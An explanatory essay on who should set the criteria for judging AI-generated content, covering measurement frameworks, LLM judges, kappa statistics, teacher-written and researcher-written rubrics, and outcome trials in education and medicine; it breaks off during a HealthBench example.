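# Who sets the criteria for judging AI-generated content: researchers, practitioners, recipients or models

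## What evaluation criteria are and how they become a measurement

Evaluation criteria for AI-generated content are the requirements for judging whether a generated lesson plan, tutoring hint or clinical summary is good. Programs produce such material faster than people can read it, so developers and researchers score it in bulk, using requirements that somebody chose. Researchers, teachers, clinicians, patients, students and language models can all supply these requirements, and they may not choose the same ones.

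Suppose a student is stuck on 3x + 5 = 20 and asks a tutoring program for a hint. The program answers, "Subtract 5 from both sides to get 3x = 15, then divide by 3, so x = 5." The hint passes on correctness, fluency and completeness. But a teacher fails it for being complete, because she thinks a hint should give only the next step and this one leaves the student nothing to do.

A *criterion* is a single stated requirement that an output can meet fully, partly or not at all, such as "the hint gives only the next step". A *dimension* is a broad quality, such as accuracy or age-appropriateness, that can cover several criteria. A *rubric* is a set of criteria with rules for scoring them, and the rules can matter as much as the criteria. The hint above scores three out of four if correctness, fluency, completeness and the teacher's requirement are worth one point each, but zero if giving away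 the answer cancels every other point.

*Stakeholders* are the people who work with the content, receive it or appear in it. *Practitioners* are stakeholders who work professionally in the domain, such as teachers and clinicians. *Recipients* are stakeholders whom the content is for or about. An *LLM judge* is a large language model prompted or trained to score outputs against criteria.

### From a vague concept to a score

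People understand the phrase "a helpful hint", but few would apply it identically. Political scientists have long had the same problem with "democracy". Two of them, Robert Adcock and David Collier, described in *Measurement Validity* (2001) the stages by which a researcher turns such a word into a number. Wallach, Desai and colleagues applied a version of that framework to generative AI in *Position* (2025).

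In their version, the first step is *systematization*, which narrows a loose cluster of meanings into an explicit definition based on things one can observe. A helpful hint, for example, might be defined as one that states or prompts the step the student needs next, reveals no later step and contains no mathematical error. The second step, *operationalization*, turns the definition into an instrument. This could be instructions for human raters or a prompt for an LLM judge, plus a rule for combining the answers. The third step, *application*, is running the instrument on a sample of outputs and collecting the scores. Wallach and colleagues add a process for checking whether the scores mean what they should, and the researcher may return to any earlier point depending on the results.

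Their running example is text that demeans social groups. The researcher picks the groups, settles on a definition, and then searches the literature for linguistic patterns that mark such text, such as equating a group with an animal. The instrument counts these patterns in each output and totals them. Members of the groups might then object that the list omits a pattern, such as calling disabled people "inspirational". More careful counting would not reveal this gap, because it covers only the patterns already on the list.

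Stakeholders are usually involved too late for this kind of objection to affect the criteria. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) used workshops to involve communities from the first step. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, they observe that participants are "typically only involved at the end of the process", as raters of finished outputs. If a researcher gives the teacher fifty hints and a five-point scale for fluency, she has nowhere to record her complaint. A scale for "overall quality" would let her give the hint a low mark, but not explain why. Work on stakeholder criteria involves her at the first step, where she helps decide what "helpful" means before anyone builds the instrument.

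Wallach and colleagues argue that keeping the first two steps apart lets users, policymakers and members of marginalized communities debate a definition without understanding classifiers or scoring functions. When researchers skip the definition, somebody still makes the choices, but less visibly. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotyping in language models, were built almost directly from a general description of a stereotype. Their crowdworkers had to decide for themselves, for example, whether a factually true generalization about a group is a stereotype. In effect, the crowdworkers set part of the criteria, possibly in contradictory ways, and nobody wrote those criteria down.

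Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) write in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* that evaluations of generative AI skip systematization more often than any other step, mostly because of the effort it takes. People may grasp a concept intuitively without being able to spell it out, and any definition can be too vague or too narrow. "The hint is pedagogically sound" is so vague that two teachers could accept opposite hints under it. "The hint names exactly one algebraic operation" would exclude a good question such as "What could you undo first to leave 3x by itself?"

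Adcock and Collier also insisted on separating disputes about a concept from disputes about its measurement. In the hint example, a teacher who wants only the next step is disputing the concept. If everybody accepts her criterion but an LLM judge still passes the full solution, the fault is in the judge, not the definition, and another round of interviews with teachers would not fix it.

### Word overlap, human ratings and LLM judges

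For most of the 2000s and 2010s, automatic metrics scored generated text by counting the words it shared with a reference text written by a person. BLEU (2002), which became the main metric for machine translation, measures how many of the output's words and short phrases also occur in the reference, and penalizes outputs that are too short. *ROUGE* (2004) introduced a family of similar counts for summaries, the simplest of which is the share of the reference's words that appear in the output. Suppose the reference hint is "Subtract 5 from both sides." The program's full solution contains all five words, so it gets a perfect score on the simplest ROUGE count. "What could you undo first to leave 3x by itself?" contains none of them and gets zero on both metrics. Nobody states a criterion in this procedure, and resemblance to the reference is used in place of all of them.

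The alternative was to use human raters, and researchers generally chose the criteria. For *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) collected ratings of machine-written news summaries on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, four dimensions taken from earlier research. The three expert raters had all written papers on summarization. Crowdworkers rated the same summaries under the same instructions, but their average scores barely correlated with the experts', so written definitions were not enough to make the two groups judge alike.

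Many studies did not even define the qualities they assessed. In *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020) reviewed 165 papers on text generation that reported human evaluations. They found 204 different names for what they judged to be 71 distinct qualities, and 279 of the 478 evaluations gave no definition of the quality being assessed.

LLM judges made evaluation cheaper. In *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, You, Cai and colleagues (2026) write that they arose because human rating did not scale and older metrics did not capture meaning. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which one language model evaluates another's outputs, typically with criteria or a rubric. An early example is *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (2023). Its prompt gave ChatGPT a written definition of each of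 the four summary dimensions, followed by the article and the summary, and asked for ratings. Scoring the whole SummEval collection cost about $3.20, against an estimated 10 to 20 times as much for human raters.

LLM judging is still cheap in absolute terms. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three inexpensive LLM judges the same 5,003 questions, each about how one output fares on one criterion. This cost roughly $2 to $20 per judge, or less than half a cent per verdict. A classifier-like model that returns only probabilities answered all of them for about six cents.

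More importantly, the criterion is now just a sentence in a prompt. An evaluator can replace the definition of fluency with the teacher's requirement and run the same model again. *PReMISE* (2026) concludes that changing the rubric changes what the judge measures, even when the judge stays the same. Much of the expense has therefore moved from applying criteria to deciding on them, which makes it harder to justify a researcher's default list by its lower cost. Newer judges can also run code or look things up before they answer, so a judge of algebra hints could check the solution instead of estimating whether it looks right. A judge may still interpret the teacher's sentence differently from how she meant it, so evaluators compare its scores with human ones.

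### Measuring agreement

Two kinds of statistic dominate those comparisons. The older is *rank correlation*, which measures how closely two sets of scores agree on the order of the things scored. For summarization systems, this can mean checking, for every possible pair, whether the system that scores higher on the metric is also the one human raters prefer. Kendall's tau, a common version, is the share of pairs on which the two orders match minus the share on which they differ. It ranges from 1 for identical orders, through 0 for no relation, to −1 for exactly reversed ones.

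Fabbri and colleagues used tau to compare the overlap metrics with their experts' judgments. On coherence, ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words two texts share, reached 0.07, and BLEU reached 0.12. Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.07 means that the metric and the experts ordered about 54 of every 100 pairs of systems the same way, compared with 50 by chance. The simplest ROUGE count did better on consistency, at 0.53. Fabbri and colleagues suspect this is partly because the systems of the day copied so much from their source articles. If so, word overlap would track factual consistency less well once systems began to paraphrase.

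Rank correlation does not measure the level of the scores. If a teacher gives three hints 3, 4 and 5 and an LLM judge gives them 1, 2 and 3, the correlation is perfect even though the two never give the same hint the same score. Real judges show a milder form of this. Rao and Callison-Burch found that on six of seven sets of graded ratings, every LLM judge they tested scored lower on average than the human raters. The difference matters little for deciding which of two tutoring programs is better, but it matters a great deal when a school blocks every hint that scores below 3.

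Evaluators who care about the verdicts themselves count how often two raters give the same one. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which did much to establish the method, reported that strong models matched human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as human experts matched one another. A raw percentage like that is hard to interpret alone, because two raters who pay no attention to the outputs will still coincide fairly often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

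kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each accept or reject 100 hints, with these results:

| | Rater B accepts | Rater B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A accepts | 85 | 5 |
| Rater A rejects | 5 | 5 |

The two raters agree on 90 of 100 hints, so observed agreement is 0.90. Each rater accepts 90 hints. If they judged at random at that rate, they would both accept 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the hints and both reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so chance agreement is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44, which means their agreement is less than halfway from chance to perfect.

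A second formula, the *prevalence-adjusted* kappa, assumes that acceptance and rejection are equally likely instead of using the raters' actual rates. Chance agreement for two categories is then always 0.50, and the formula simplifies to 2 × observed agreement − 1. For the same 100 hints, it gives 0.80.

The gap between 0.44 and 0.80 comes entirely from how rare rejections are. If the raters had jointly accepted 45 hints, jointly rejected 45 and split on the same 10, both formulas would have given 0.80. Agreeing on good hints is easy when nearly all hints are good. Each rater rejected ten hints, and only five of those were the same. An LLM judge that accepted everything would match Rater A on 90 hints out of 100 and get a prevalence-adjusted kappa of 0.80, while its ordinary kappa would be zero. Ordinary kappa therefore seems the better measure for an evaluator meant to catch bad hints, although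 some people consider it defective because it can give a much lower figure for the same rate of disagreement. The adjusted figure is still useful beside it, because it shows when a low kappa comes from a lopsided sample rather than frequent disagreement.

*Judge's Verdict* (2025) therefore compares LLM judges with people using kappa as well as correlation. *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended legal tasks, reports both raw agreement and kappa for a real judge. Three legal experts and an LLM judge scored the same responses against the same rubrics, and on average the judge agreed with an expert 79.36% of the time, with a kappa of 0.589. These figures imply chance agreement of about 0.50. If the items were pass-or-fail, the verdicts were split fairly evenly, and the prevalence-adjusted kappa would be 0.587, almost the same as the ordinary kappa. The invented raters have higher raw agreement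 than this judge (90% against 79%) but a lower kappa (0.44 against 0.59).

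## The case for criteria set by researchers

Researchers wrote the criteria for most of the evaluations described so far, partly because they ran them. One argument for keeping it that way is that shared criteria make results comparable. If every school defined a helpful hint for itself, the same tutoring program could pass in one school and fail in the next, and nobody could tell whether this year's program was better than last year's. *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (Jurenka, Kunesch et al., 2024) describes a similar problem among research groups, which scored their AI tutors on their own metrics and so made the tutors hard to compare. Jurenka and colleagues, who were building a tutor at Google, thought a shared framework would probably do more for progress than any single product.

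Medicine has had shared tests for longer. *How to benchmark medical AI agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues, 2026) points out that a standard benchmark also determines which problem a field works on and what counts as solving it. Shared radiology datasets, for example, let researchers compare imaging models systematically.

Researchers can also test whether a practice works, while a practitioner may follow it out of habit. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google's LearnLM team and the tutoring platform Eedi report a trial in five UK secondary schools, where human tutors supervised a model that questioned students until they found their own mistakes. One tutor said her main goal had previously been to identify the student's misconception herself. Three of the five tutors interviewed said supervising the model had developed their own teaching.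 If the tutors had written the criteria before the trial, they might have left out a way of questioning that they came to admire.

Convenience can also influence how tutors and students judge a model. When the team asked all 17 tutors for the model's most useful feature, 14 chose being able to support several students at once. That is a benefit, but it does not show that any student learned more. For students, a full solution is convenient because it is the quickest way to finish the homework. A researcher who neither teaches the class nor does the homework has less reason to favor either kind of convenience.

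### Where researchers get their criteria

Google's rubrics for AI tutors draw mainly on learning science, but teachers and learners had a part in them. Jurenka and colleagues held UK workshops with 60 learners, mostly university students, and 34 educators, mostly high school teachers. They interviewed six teachers and academics, and followed three adults through a Python course while researchers played the AI tutor over chat. They combined what they heard with literature reviews to produce five principles:

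- encourage active learning
- manage cognitive load, for instance by breaking information into small pieces
- deepen metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking
- stimulate curiosity
- adapt to the learner's goals and needs

Teachers then advised on turning these principles into behaviors a rater could observe. Practitioners and recipients therefore supplied material, while researchers decided which principles to keep and cited studies for each. For the scoring, Jurenka and colleagues considered educators the most valid judges of teaching, because learners cannot always recognize good teaching or accurate content.

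One item in this rubric, not giving away answers too quickly, matches the complaint of the teacher who failed the algebra hint. Both the educators and the learners, who took pride in working things out, had asked for this. But the item has no upper limit, so a tutor can satisfy it by withholding help for far too long. The final version of Google's tutor scored worse on it than earlier versions. The team had deliberately steered the model that way after hearing that needless questions were slowing learners down and frustrating them.

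The revised rubric in *LearnLM* (2024) has 29 items under the same five principles. Experts with tutoring experience used it to rate conversations in which other experts played students, across 49 scenarios, and also said which of two tutors they preferred. On average they favored Google's LearnLM over GPT-4o by 31%, over Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 11%, and over Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model it was built on, by 13%. The experts who had played the students had no substantial preference between LearnLM and either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro. The raters may have noticed good teaching that is hard to see in the student's role, or they may have rewarded qualities that make little difference to someone in that role.

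Shared criteria make it possible to compare rival models. *Evaluating Gemini in an arena for learning* (2025), for example, compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with its rivals on pedagogy principles. Comparing results across years is harder because the LearnLM team changed its criteria between its first two rubrics, rewording items and splitting some that covered two things at once. The team also belonged to the company whose model ranked first, which shows that criteria can be independent of a tool's users but still be set by its maker.

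By then the team had stopped trying to define ideal tutoring for everyone. After more than 20 interviews with schools, companies and other organizations, it concluded that good behavior in one setting could conflict with good behavior in another, and that the teacher or developer should specify which behavior they wanted. Each scenario therefore included its own instructions, such as keeping answers brief or refusing to write the student's code. This was only a partial concession to practitioners, because scoring still used the shared rubric.

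In health, researchers have relied more on earlier evaluations. *Towards a Domain Expert Evaluation Framework for Conversational Search in Healthcare* (Degachi, Dhar and colleagues, 2025) briefly surveys the origins of existing frameworks. Three were based on literature reviews of human evaluations of language models in healthcare, metrics for language models in general, and the quality of health information. Other researchers adapted frameworks meant for similar material, such as patient education leaflets. Only one framework drew on clinicians, through focus groups combined with earlier work, and its developers did not explain how the discussions had shaped the criteria.

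Drawing criteria from a literature review takes little effort, pools the judgment of many earlier evaluators, and keeps new results comparable with old ones. But it also carries over whatever those evaluators overlooked. Health practitioners interviewed by Degachi and colleagues said that a system should ask about a person's circumstances before advising, a requirement that earlier frameworks had barely discussed.

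Where no suitable literature exists, experts can propose criteria directly. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues do this for medical agents, systems that gather information, order tests and adjust their plans as results come in. They want evaluators to ask whether each action was sensible at that point and whether the agent avoided unsafe steps and unnecessary tests and costs. An agent that correctly diagnosed abdominal pain after a string of needless scans would score lower. Patients worried about their pain have little reason to ask for fewer scans, so they could easily leave this criterion out if they alone drew up the list.

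Clinicians often disagree about how best to reach a diagnosis, so Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues would define a range of acceptable practice instead of one right answer. Panels from several specialties would set the limits of that range by formal consensus methods, drawing on guidelines and simulated patient encounters. *Challenges of Single-Reference Benchmarks for Clinical Reasoning* makes a related proposal that evaluators also judge the quality of the reasoning shown to the clinician, so that an unusual answer would not automatically count as an error. Neither proposal comes with a trial showing that agents with higher scores treat patients better.

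### Whether outcomes should decide

Under a stricter version of the researchers' case, a criterion would count only if content that met it left students knowing more or patients better off, whatever teachers or theorists thought of the criterion.

Few studies can supply that evidence. Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford reviewed 1,686 papers on AI in education for the AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026). Only 52 papers, about 3%, met their standard for testing cause and effect. Of the 868 papers added since their previous review, 201 were randomized trials or quasi-experiments, and only 32 of those met it. A language model did the first screening and may have discarded some good studies.

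The review found that AI was more likely to help students when they used it to understand new material than when it produced work for them, although neither use helped consistently. Schwartz (2026) reported in Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* that almost all the uses came with caveats.

In several studies, undergraduates liked AI support or found their work easier with it, but learned no more than others. Those tools would have met a criterion such as "students find the explanation helpful." In an exploratory analysis of American college students, those who mainly had AI draft for them handed in better essays while they had the tool, but the advantage disappeared when they later wrote without it. A rubric for essay quality could have been accurate about the essays and still misleading about what the students had learned.

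For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues ran an Oxford-led trial that gave 1,298 people written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it. Tested alone, the three language models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models identified them in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group who used any source they liked. The scenarios were invented, so the trial did not measure anyone's health, but it is strong evidence against using a model's medical accuracy as a measure of its usefulness to the public. A model that gives accurate answers when tested alone can still fail to help because a person leaves out a symptom or misreads the reply.

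Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, would build all evaluation around this kind of result. Their framework, SCU-GenEval, replaces the quality of the output with *utility*, the change in what a person can do:

utility = capability after using the system − capability before

Capability includes several separate measures, such as how much a student retains and whether she can solve a new kind of problem. Say a student solves 4 of 10 equations alone, 9 with the tutoring program open, and 5 alone a week later. The program helps her solve 5 more equations while it is open, and her lasting gain is 1. Even that gain may come from ordinary lessons during the week, so an evaluator would also need a comparison group.

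An evaluator using SCU-GenEval lists the people affected and their goals, chooses measures for each goal, works out how the system might change people's behavior, and then tracks the measures over time. The evaluator keeps each group's results separate, because a good average can hide harm to some groups.

Mondal and Bhardwaj draw their evidence from 28 cases that others had already documented, and they do not list a new user study among their contributions. Some of the cases concern older predictive systems, such as a hospital alarm that missed 67% of sepsis cases, and so bear only indirectly on generated content. Their worked example, a company deciding whether to give 5,000 engineers a coding assistant, is hypothetical. The framework also leaves partly open who sets the criteria, because somebody still has to decide which capabilities matter and, if the company wants a single score, how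 much weight each one gets.

Google's tutoring rubric has not had this kind of test either. The LearnLM team wrote in 2024 that evidence supported its principles, but that it was unclear how well high ratings translated into learning. The UK trial the following year measured learning among 165 students aged 13 to 15. After help from the supervised model, students answered the first question on the next topic correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% after help from a human tutor alone and 56.2% after a prewritten hint. The model's advantage of 5.5 percentage points over human tutors is likely but not certain, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +12.4.

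The trial involved only one model, so it cannot show whether a tutor with higher rubric scores teaches better. Human tutors also checked every message. They sent 76.4% of them with at most a character or two changed, and their most common reason for stepping in was pacing, because the model kept asking questions after students had lost patience. Jurenka and colleagues had the same problem with their item on giving away answers. The trial supports applying a principle from learning science when a practitioner is on hand to decide when to stop applying it.

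Results from one setting may also fail to hold in another. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes two studies by one researcher. The first suggested that a little AI-supported math practice might help struggling middle schoolers, while the second found that an AI assistant hurt college students' engagement and grades. Pooling studies does not reliably solve this problem. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit that found serious flaws in the syntheses themselves.

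The evidence on AI and learning is also changing quickly. In January 2026 the economist David Deming could find only a few good studies, and they showed that AI without guardrails harmed learning. By November he had read more than 75, mostly randomized trials, and found some cause for optimism (Deming, 2026, *The education of an AI skeptic*). A rubric based on these studies might have needed rewriting within the year.

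Outcome evidence therefore seems more useful for identifying a bad criterion than for writing a complete rubric. Developers also need a faster way to evaluate models. The LearnLM team notes that scoring outputs against a fixed standard is quick and shows directly where a model falls short, whereas a learning trial takes months and may not reveal which feature of the tutor affected the result.

### Lesson plans that a rubric barely separated

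The main objection to researchers' criteria is that they can miss what practitioners see. *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the clearest evidence. It compared three ways of generating math and science activities for secondary schools. The first was a single simple prompt of the kind a busy teacher might write. The second was a pipeline of five AI agents, each handling one stage of the design. In the third, three agents with different teaching philosophies drafted activities, criticized one another's drafts and revised them, and a fourth agent picked the best.

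Each of the three systems produced one activity per objective for the same ten learning objectives, making 30 in all. Twenty practicing teachers rated activities from all three and wrote comments. Their rubric came from Quality Matters K-12, an established set of standards, and covered alignment with the objectives, active learning, instructor feedback and interaction among learners. An LLM judge scored the 30 activities on the same rubric.

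| System | Teachers' mean score (out of 11) | LLM judge's mean score (out of 11) | Teachers' comments, in brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 9.55 | 10.2 | Relevant, but handouts needed a lot of editing |
| Pipeline | 9.05 | 10.1 | Well structured, but sometimes generic |
| Discussion | 10.05 | 10.6 | Creative and complete, but sometimes too much for one lesson |

The teachers' total scores did not differ significantly in the main test (p = 0.083). Of the four criteria, only active learning showed a significant difference. Agreement among the teachers, measured with a version of kappa for more than two raters, was −0.016, or slightly worse than chance.

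The LLM judge's scores differed even less between the systems. Wang and colleagues had it score 90 more activities from three other models, and every combination of model and system got full marks on both alignment and active learning. On a second, 17-item rubric drawn from learning science, average totals ran from 65.5 to 67.8 out of 68, so on either rubric a better lesson plan could score little or no higher.

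The comments were much less uniform. Teachers called the discussion system's ideas "so creative", liked an urban planning theme that gave the geometry a purpose, and welcomed ready-made worksheets. Wang and colleagues conclude that standard rubrics may miss what experienced teachers mean by quality.

That conclusion is plausible, but the numbers are consistent with others. The teachers' scores were mostly high, which can lower kappa by itself. The teachers also found a difference on active learning, while the LLM judge gave everything full marks on the same criterion, so the problem there seems to be the judge rather than the rubric.

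Free comments are also harder to replicate than scores. Wang and colleagues sorted them into themes but do not report how many teachers favored each system or whether a second person sorted the comments the same way. The comments and scores conflict on the other two systems. Wang and colleagues write that teachers often saw the pipeline as better than the single prompt, yet the same teachers gave it a lower average score. Without a count, it is difficult to say which result to believe.

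Researchers can make people's comments easier to check by sorting them with a published codebook, a list of defined themes, so that another team could repeat the count. The *LearnLM* team sorted 203 explanations of people's preferences this way and hid the models' names from whoever did the sorting. Of the 94 explanations favoring LearnLM, 31 mentioned how far the tutor challenged the learner, compared with 13 of the 80 favoring another model.

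Praise from teachers also does not show that students benefit. Wang and colleagues did not try the activities in a classroom, and some of what teachers liked, such as the worksheets, mainly saved the teachers work. Walker and colleagues describe a study in which giving teachers an AI support tool lowered their students' motivation and confidence, so what is convenient for teachers can harm students.

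The objection is still partly right, because the four Quality Matters criteria did not cover creativity, real-world context or readiness for the classroom. Teachers who cared about these qualities could not record them in a score. A researcher could add a criterion such as "includes a worksheet that students can use as printed", which other raters could then apply, but the researcher would first have to learn from teachers that it mattered.

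## The case for criteria set by teachers and clinicians, and how they are elicited

Teachers and clinicians know a great deal about their work that nobody has written down. A math teacher knows which mistake most of her students will make with 3x + 5 = 20, how long they will try before giving up, and whether a confusing hint will take up a minute or the rest of the lesson. A researcher who takes criteria from published studies will miss much of this, just as the rubric for AI-written lesson plans left out the worksheets that teachers wanted.

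Medicine has far more written guidance, but that guidance also has gaps. *Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (Kaul and Khurshid, 2026) describes the published case of an 87-year-old woman with heart failure and swollen feet. Her physician realized that one of her heart drugs was contributing to the swelling, and that the diuretic she took for the swelling was worsening her low potassium. The physician stopped the heart drug, reduced the diuretic and successfully treated both the heart condition and the swelling. OpenEvidence, an AI service that cites clinical guidelines, recommended a higher dose of the diuretic.

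Guidelines do not usually cover chains of side effects like this one, so a rubric that rewarded following guidelines could have favored the worse plan. A clinician who has seen such chains could write a better criterion, such as "checks whether a current drug explains the symptom before treating it with another." Kaul and Khurshid chose this case to make a point, so it does not show how often such knowledge changes a decision.

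Practitioners rarely hold this knowledge as a list of criteria, so researchers have to elicit it. Each method makes some criteria more likely to come up than others.

### Interviews and focus groups

In a *scenario interview*, a researcher shows one practitioner a concrete situation, usually with a sample output, and asks what she would do. A teacher might say, "I wouldn't use this hint," and, when asked why, explain that it does the division for the student. Another question or two might lead to the criterion that a hint should give only the next step. Scenarios help because people often find it easier to spot a bad hint than to define a good one.

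The choice of samples also limits which criteria come up. If every sample hint is mathematically correct, the teacher may never mention accuracy, and a researcher who counts her answers could wrongly conclude that she does not care about it. Leading questions are another risk, since a tired interviewee may accept the researcher's wording. Developers who build an LLM judge directly from expert interviews build these gaps into it.

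In a *focus group*, several practitioners discuss the same examples. They remind one another of things each would have forgotten alone, and a colleague can tell more easily than a researcher when a criterion is unrealistic. But confident speakers talk more, and people may keep unpopular views to themselves. Unlike a formal consensus panel, a focus group has no procedure for reaching agreement, so the researcher may end up with incompatible criteria and no way to choose between them.

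### Two days with 61 mathematics educators

In a *workshop*, participants write rubrics, so the researcher has those as well as a record of the discussion. In *Practitioner Voices Summit*, Demszky, Mah and Higgins (2026) describe in detail a workshop they ran at Stanford in June 2025. More than 300 people applied. The organizers chose 61 mathematics educators from 22 states, 50 of them classroom teachers, and tried to mix grade levels, kinds of school and attitudes to AI.

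The first morning started with a card game about the participants' values and a short introduction to how language models work. Small groups then picked a teaching problem, such as writing a culturally relevant word problem for students from Mexico. They tried to solve it with ChatGPT and listed what made its help good or bad. On the second morning, the participants had ten minutes to draft a personal rubric that described low and high performance for each criterion. They showed the draft to a partner, revised it and discussed it with their table.

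One recorded discussion shows how a group can turn a complaint into a criterion, where an interviewer might have stopped at the complaint. A participant called John had asked ChatGPT for an algebra problem about fair wages in Mexico, and objected that it had invented the numbers. Pamela pointed out that most math problems are made up. John answered that he minded invented figures because real data on men's and women's wages existed. At Sarah's suggestion he asked ChatGPT for its sources, and it named some organizations that publish wage data. He then settled on a more exact requirement, that the tool should give its sources without being asked.

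Discussion can also change people's minds. One instructional coach recalled a participant who was strongly against AI but moved from "a negative five" to perhaps a two or three by the end of a conversation. Demszky and colleagues present such shifts as a benefit of the summit, and they may have benefited the teachers. But the shifts also distort the results for a researcher who wants to know what skeptical teachers require, because the rubrics record what people thought after a day with mostly receptive colleagues.

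### Turning 211 criteria into counts

The summit produced rubrics for 55 teachers, with two to six criteria each and 211 criteria in all. Demszky and colleagues built a codebook to identify what the rubrics had in common. Three researchers separately read some of the rubrics and noted recurring themes. Where a teacher had written only a label, such as "Adaptability", they used her descriptions of low and high performance to work out what she meant. They grouped the resulting 18 codes under four broader themes: practical, equitable, flexible and rigorous. A single criterion could have several codes.

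To check whether different people would apply the codes in the same way, the researchers practiced on 20 rubrics, resolved their disagreements, and then coded another 10 separately. They agreed on about 93% of decisions on average, and on about 80% for the code with the least agreement (mean prevalence-adjusted kappa 0.86, ranging from 0.59 to 1.00 across codes). One researcher then coded the remaining rubrics alone.

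Demszky and colleagues chose the adjusted version because many codes apply to few criteria, but it can make agreement on a rare code look better than it is. For example, only one teacher's rubric mentioned privacy. If that rubric was not among the ten, two coders who understood the privacy code differently would still have scored a perfect 1.00 on it, because neither would have used it. The check is therefore much better evidence of agreement on the common codes than on the rare ones.

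The table shows how many of the 55 teachers had at least one criterion under a code, for 12 of the 18 codes.

| Code | Teachers | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness and transparency | 27 | Cites sources, explains itself, admits uncertainty |
| Accuracy and fidelity | 26 | Is correct and does what the teacher asked |
| Accessibility | 26 | Suits different languages, reading levels and needs |
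| Adaptability and versatility | 24 | Accepts varied input and offers several options |
| Contextual awareness | 23 | Fits the curriculum and the limits of the classroom |
| Cultural and community relevance | 23 | Reflects students' lives without clichés |
| Efficiency | 20 | Saves the teacher time and effort |
| Productive struggle | 20 | Leaves the hard thinking to the student |
| Alignment with learning objectives | 14 | Matches the goals the teacher set |
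| Teacher agency and control | 8 | Lets the teacher edit, approve and overrule |
| Guidance that improves teaching | 6 | Suggests better approaches to the teacher |
| Privacy and data governance | 1 | Handles student data properly |

Twenty of the 55 teachers wrote a criterion about productive struggle, which is close to the criterion of the teacher who failed the complete algebra hint. No code appeared in the rubrics of even half the teachers, which is a problem for developers who consult only a few. If a developer picked six of these 55 at random, there would be a 6% chance that none had written a criterion about productive struggle and a 37% chance that none had written one about teacher control. With only two teachers, the chance of missing productive struggle rises to 40%. These figures overstate the risk a little, because a teacher who left something out of a short rubric might still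 mention it in conversation. Even so, they support Demszky and colleagues' warning against small focus groups of whoever happens to be available.

Many of the criteria were about the experience of using the tool. Of the 211, 132 concerned the teacher's side of the process, 127 concerned the output, and 53 concerned both. The other 79 process criteria included whether the interface is clumsy and whether the benefit is worth the time it takes to set up. An LLM judge that sees only a finished lesson plan cannot apply criteria like these. But the codebook also puts transparency on the process side, and a judge could easily check whether a lesson plan cites its sources.

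Practical codes were the most common, applying to 122 criteria, while rigorous codes applied to 39. "Practical" here includes accuracy and trustworthiness, and accurate mathematics benefits students at least as much as their teacher, so these counts don't show that teachers put convenience before learning.

Low counts are harder to interpret, because practitioners tend to mention what they have to deal with themselves and leave out what they expect somebody else to guarantee. Demszky and colleagues think privacy hardly appeared because teachers assumed their school district would check it before approving a tool. If so, a developer who dropped privacy because of its low count would be making a serious mistake.

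Only six criteria, or 3%, called for AI that coaches the teacher, for example by pushing back on a bad idea. Nearly all the others described an assistant that carries out the teacher's plans. Teachers may not want coaching from a machine, but they had also just spent a day with ChatGPT, which mostly does what people ask. Demszky and colleagues suggest the summit did too little to help them imagine AI that works differently. The 3% is a low estimate because the researchers counted only explicit requests for coaching.

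The group was not typical either. On a five-point scale of skepticism about AI, 74% of participants rated themselves 1 or 2 and only three chose 4. Eight of the 55 teachers wrote their rubrics in groups, and the analysis counts a group's rubric once for each member, so the rubric from one group of four could add four to a count.

The lack of a fixed task probably matters more. The organizers left the task open on purpose to get a broad range of answers, and ten minutes was too short to work out details. Some of the resulting criteria are hard to score, such as the wish for a tool that "thinks like a teenager". Others conflict, with some teachers wanting extensive control over the output and others wanting a finished product quickly. Demszky and colleagues describe the criteria as a starting point to refine for particular tasks, which seems right. The criteria are good evidence of what teachers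 might care about, but nobody could use them as they stand to grade a tutoring hint.

### Physicians' criteria for one conversation at a time

Case-by-case rubric writing begins with a specific task. A developer gives clinicians one conversation and asks what the next reply should contain, rather than what makes medical advice good in general. The best-known example is OpenAI's HealthBench (2025). OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practiced in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The physicians covered 26 specialties. Most of the conversations are synthetic.

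HealthBench has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 distinct criteria. In each conversation, either a member of the public or a health professional is talking to a model. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. A positive criterion describes something the reply should do, and a negative one describes a mistake. An LLM judge, GPT-4.1, decides which criteria the reply meets, and the score is:

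score = total points of all criteria met / total points of the positive criteria

If the result is below 0, it becomes 0.

Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, show how this works for a medical assistant that their company sells. A user writes that a patient with hemophilia, a disorder that prevents normal clotting, has a joint bleed that will not stop. The patient has received clotting factor, but blood pressure is still falling. The assistant's reply covers fluids and more clotting factor but leaves out any advice to call for help.

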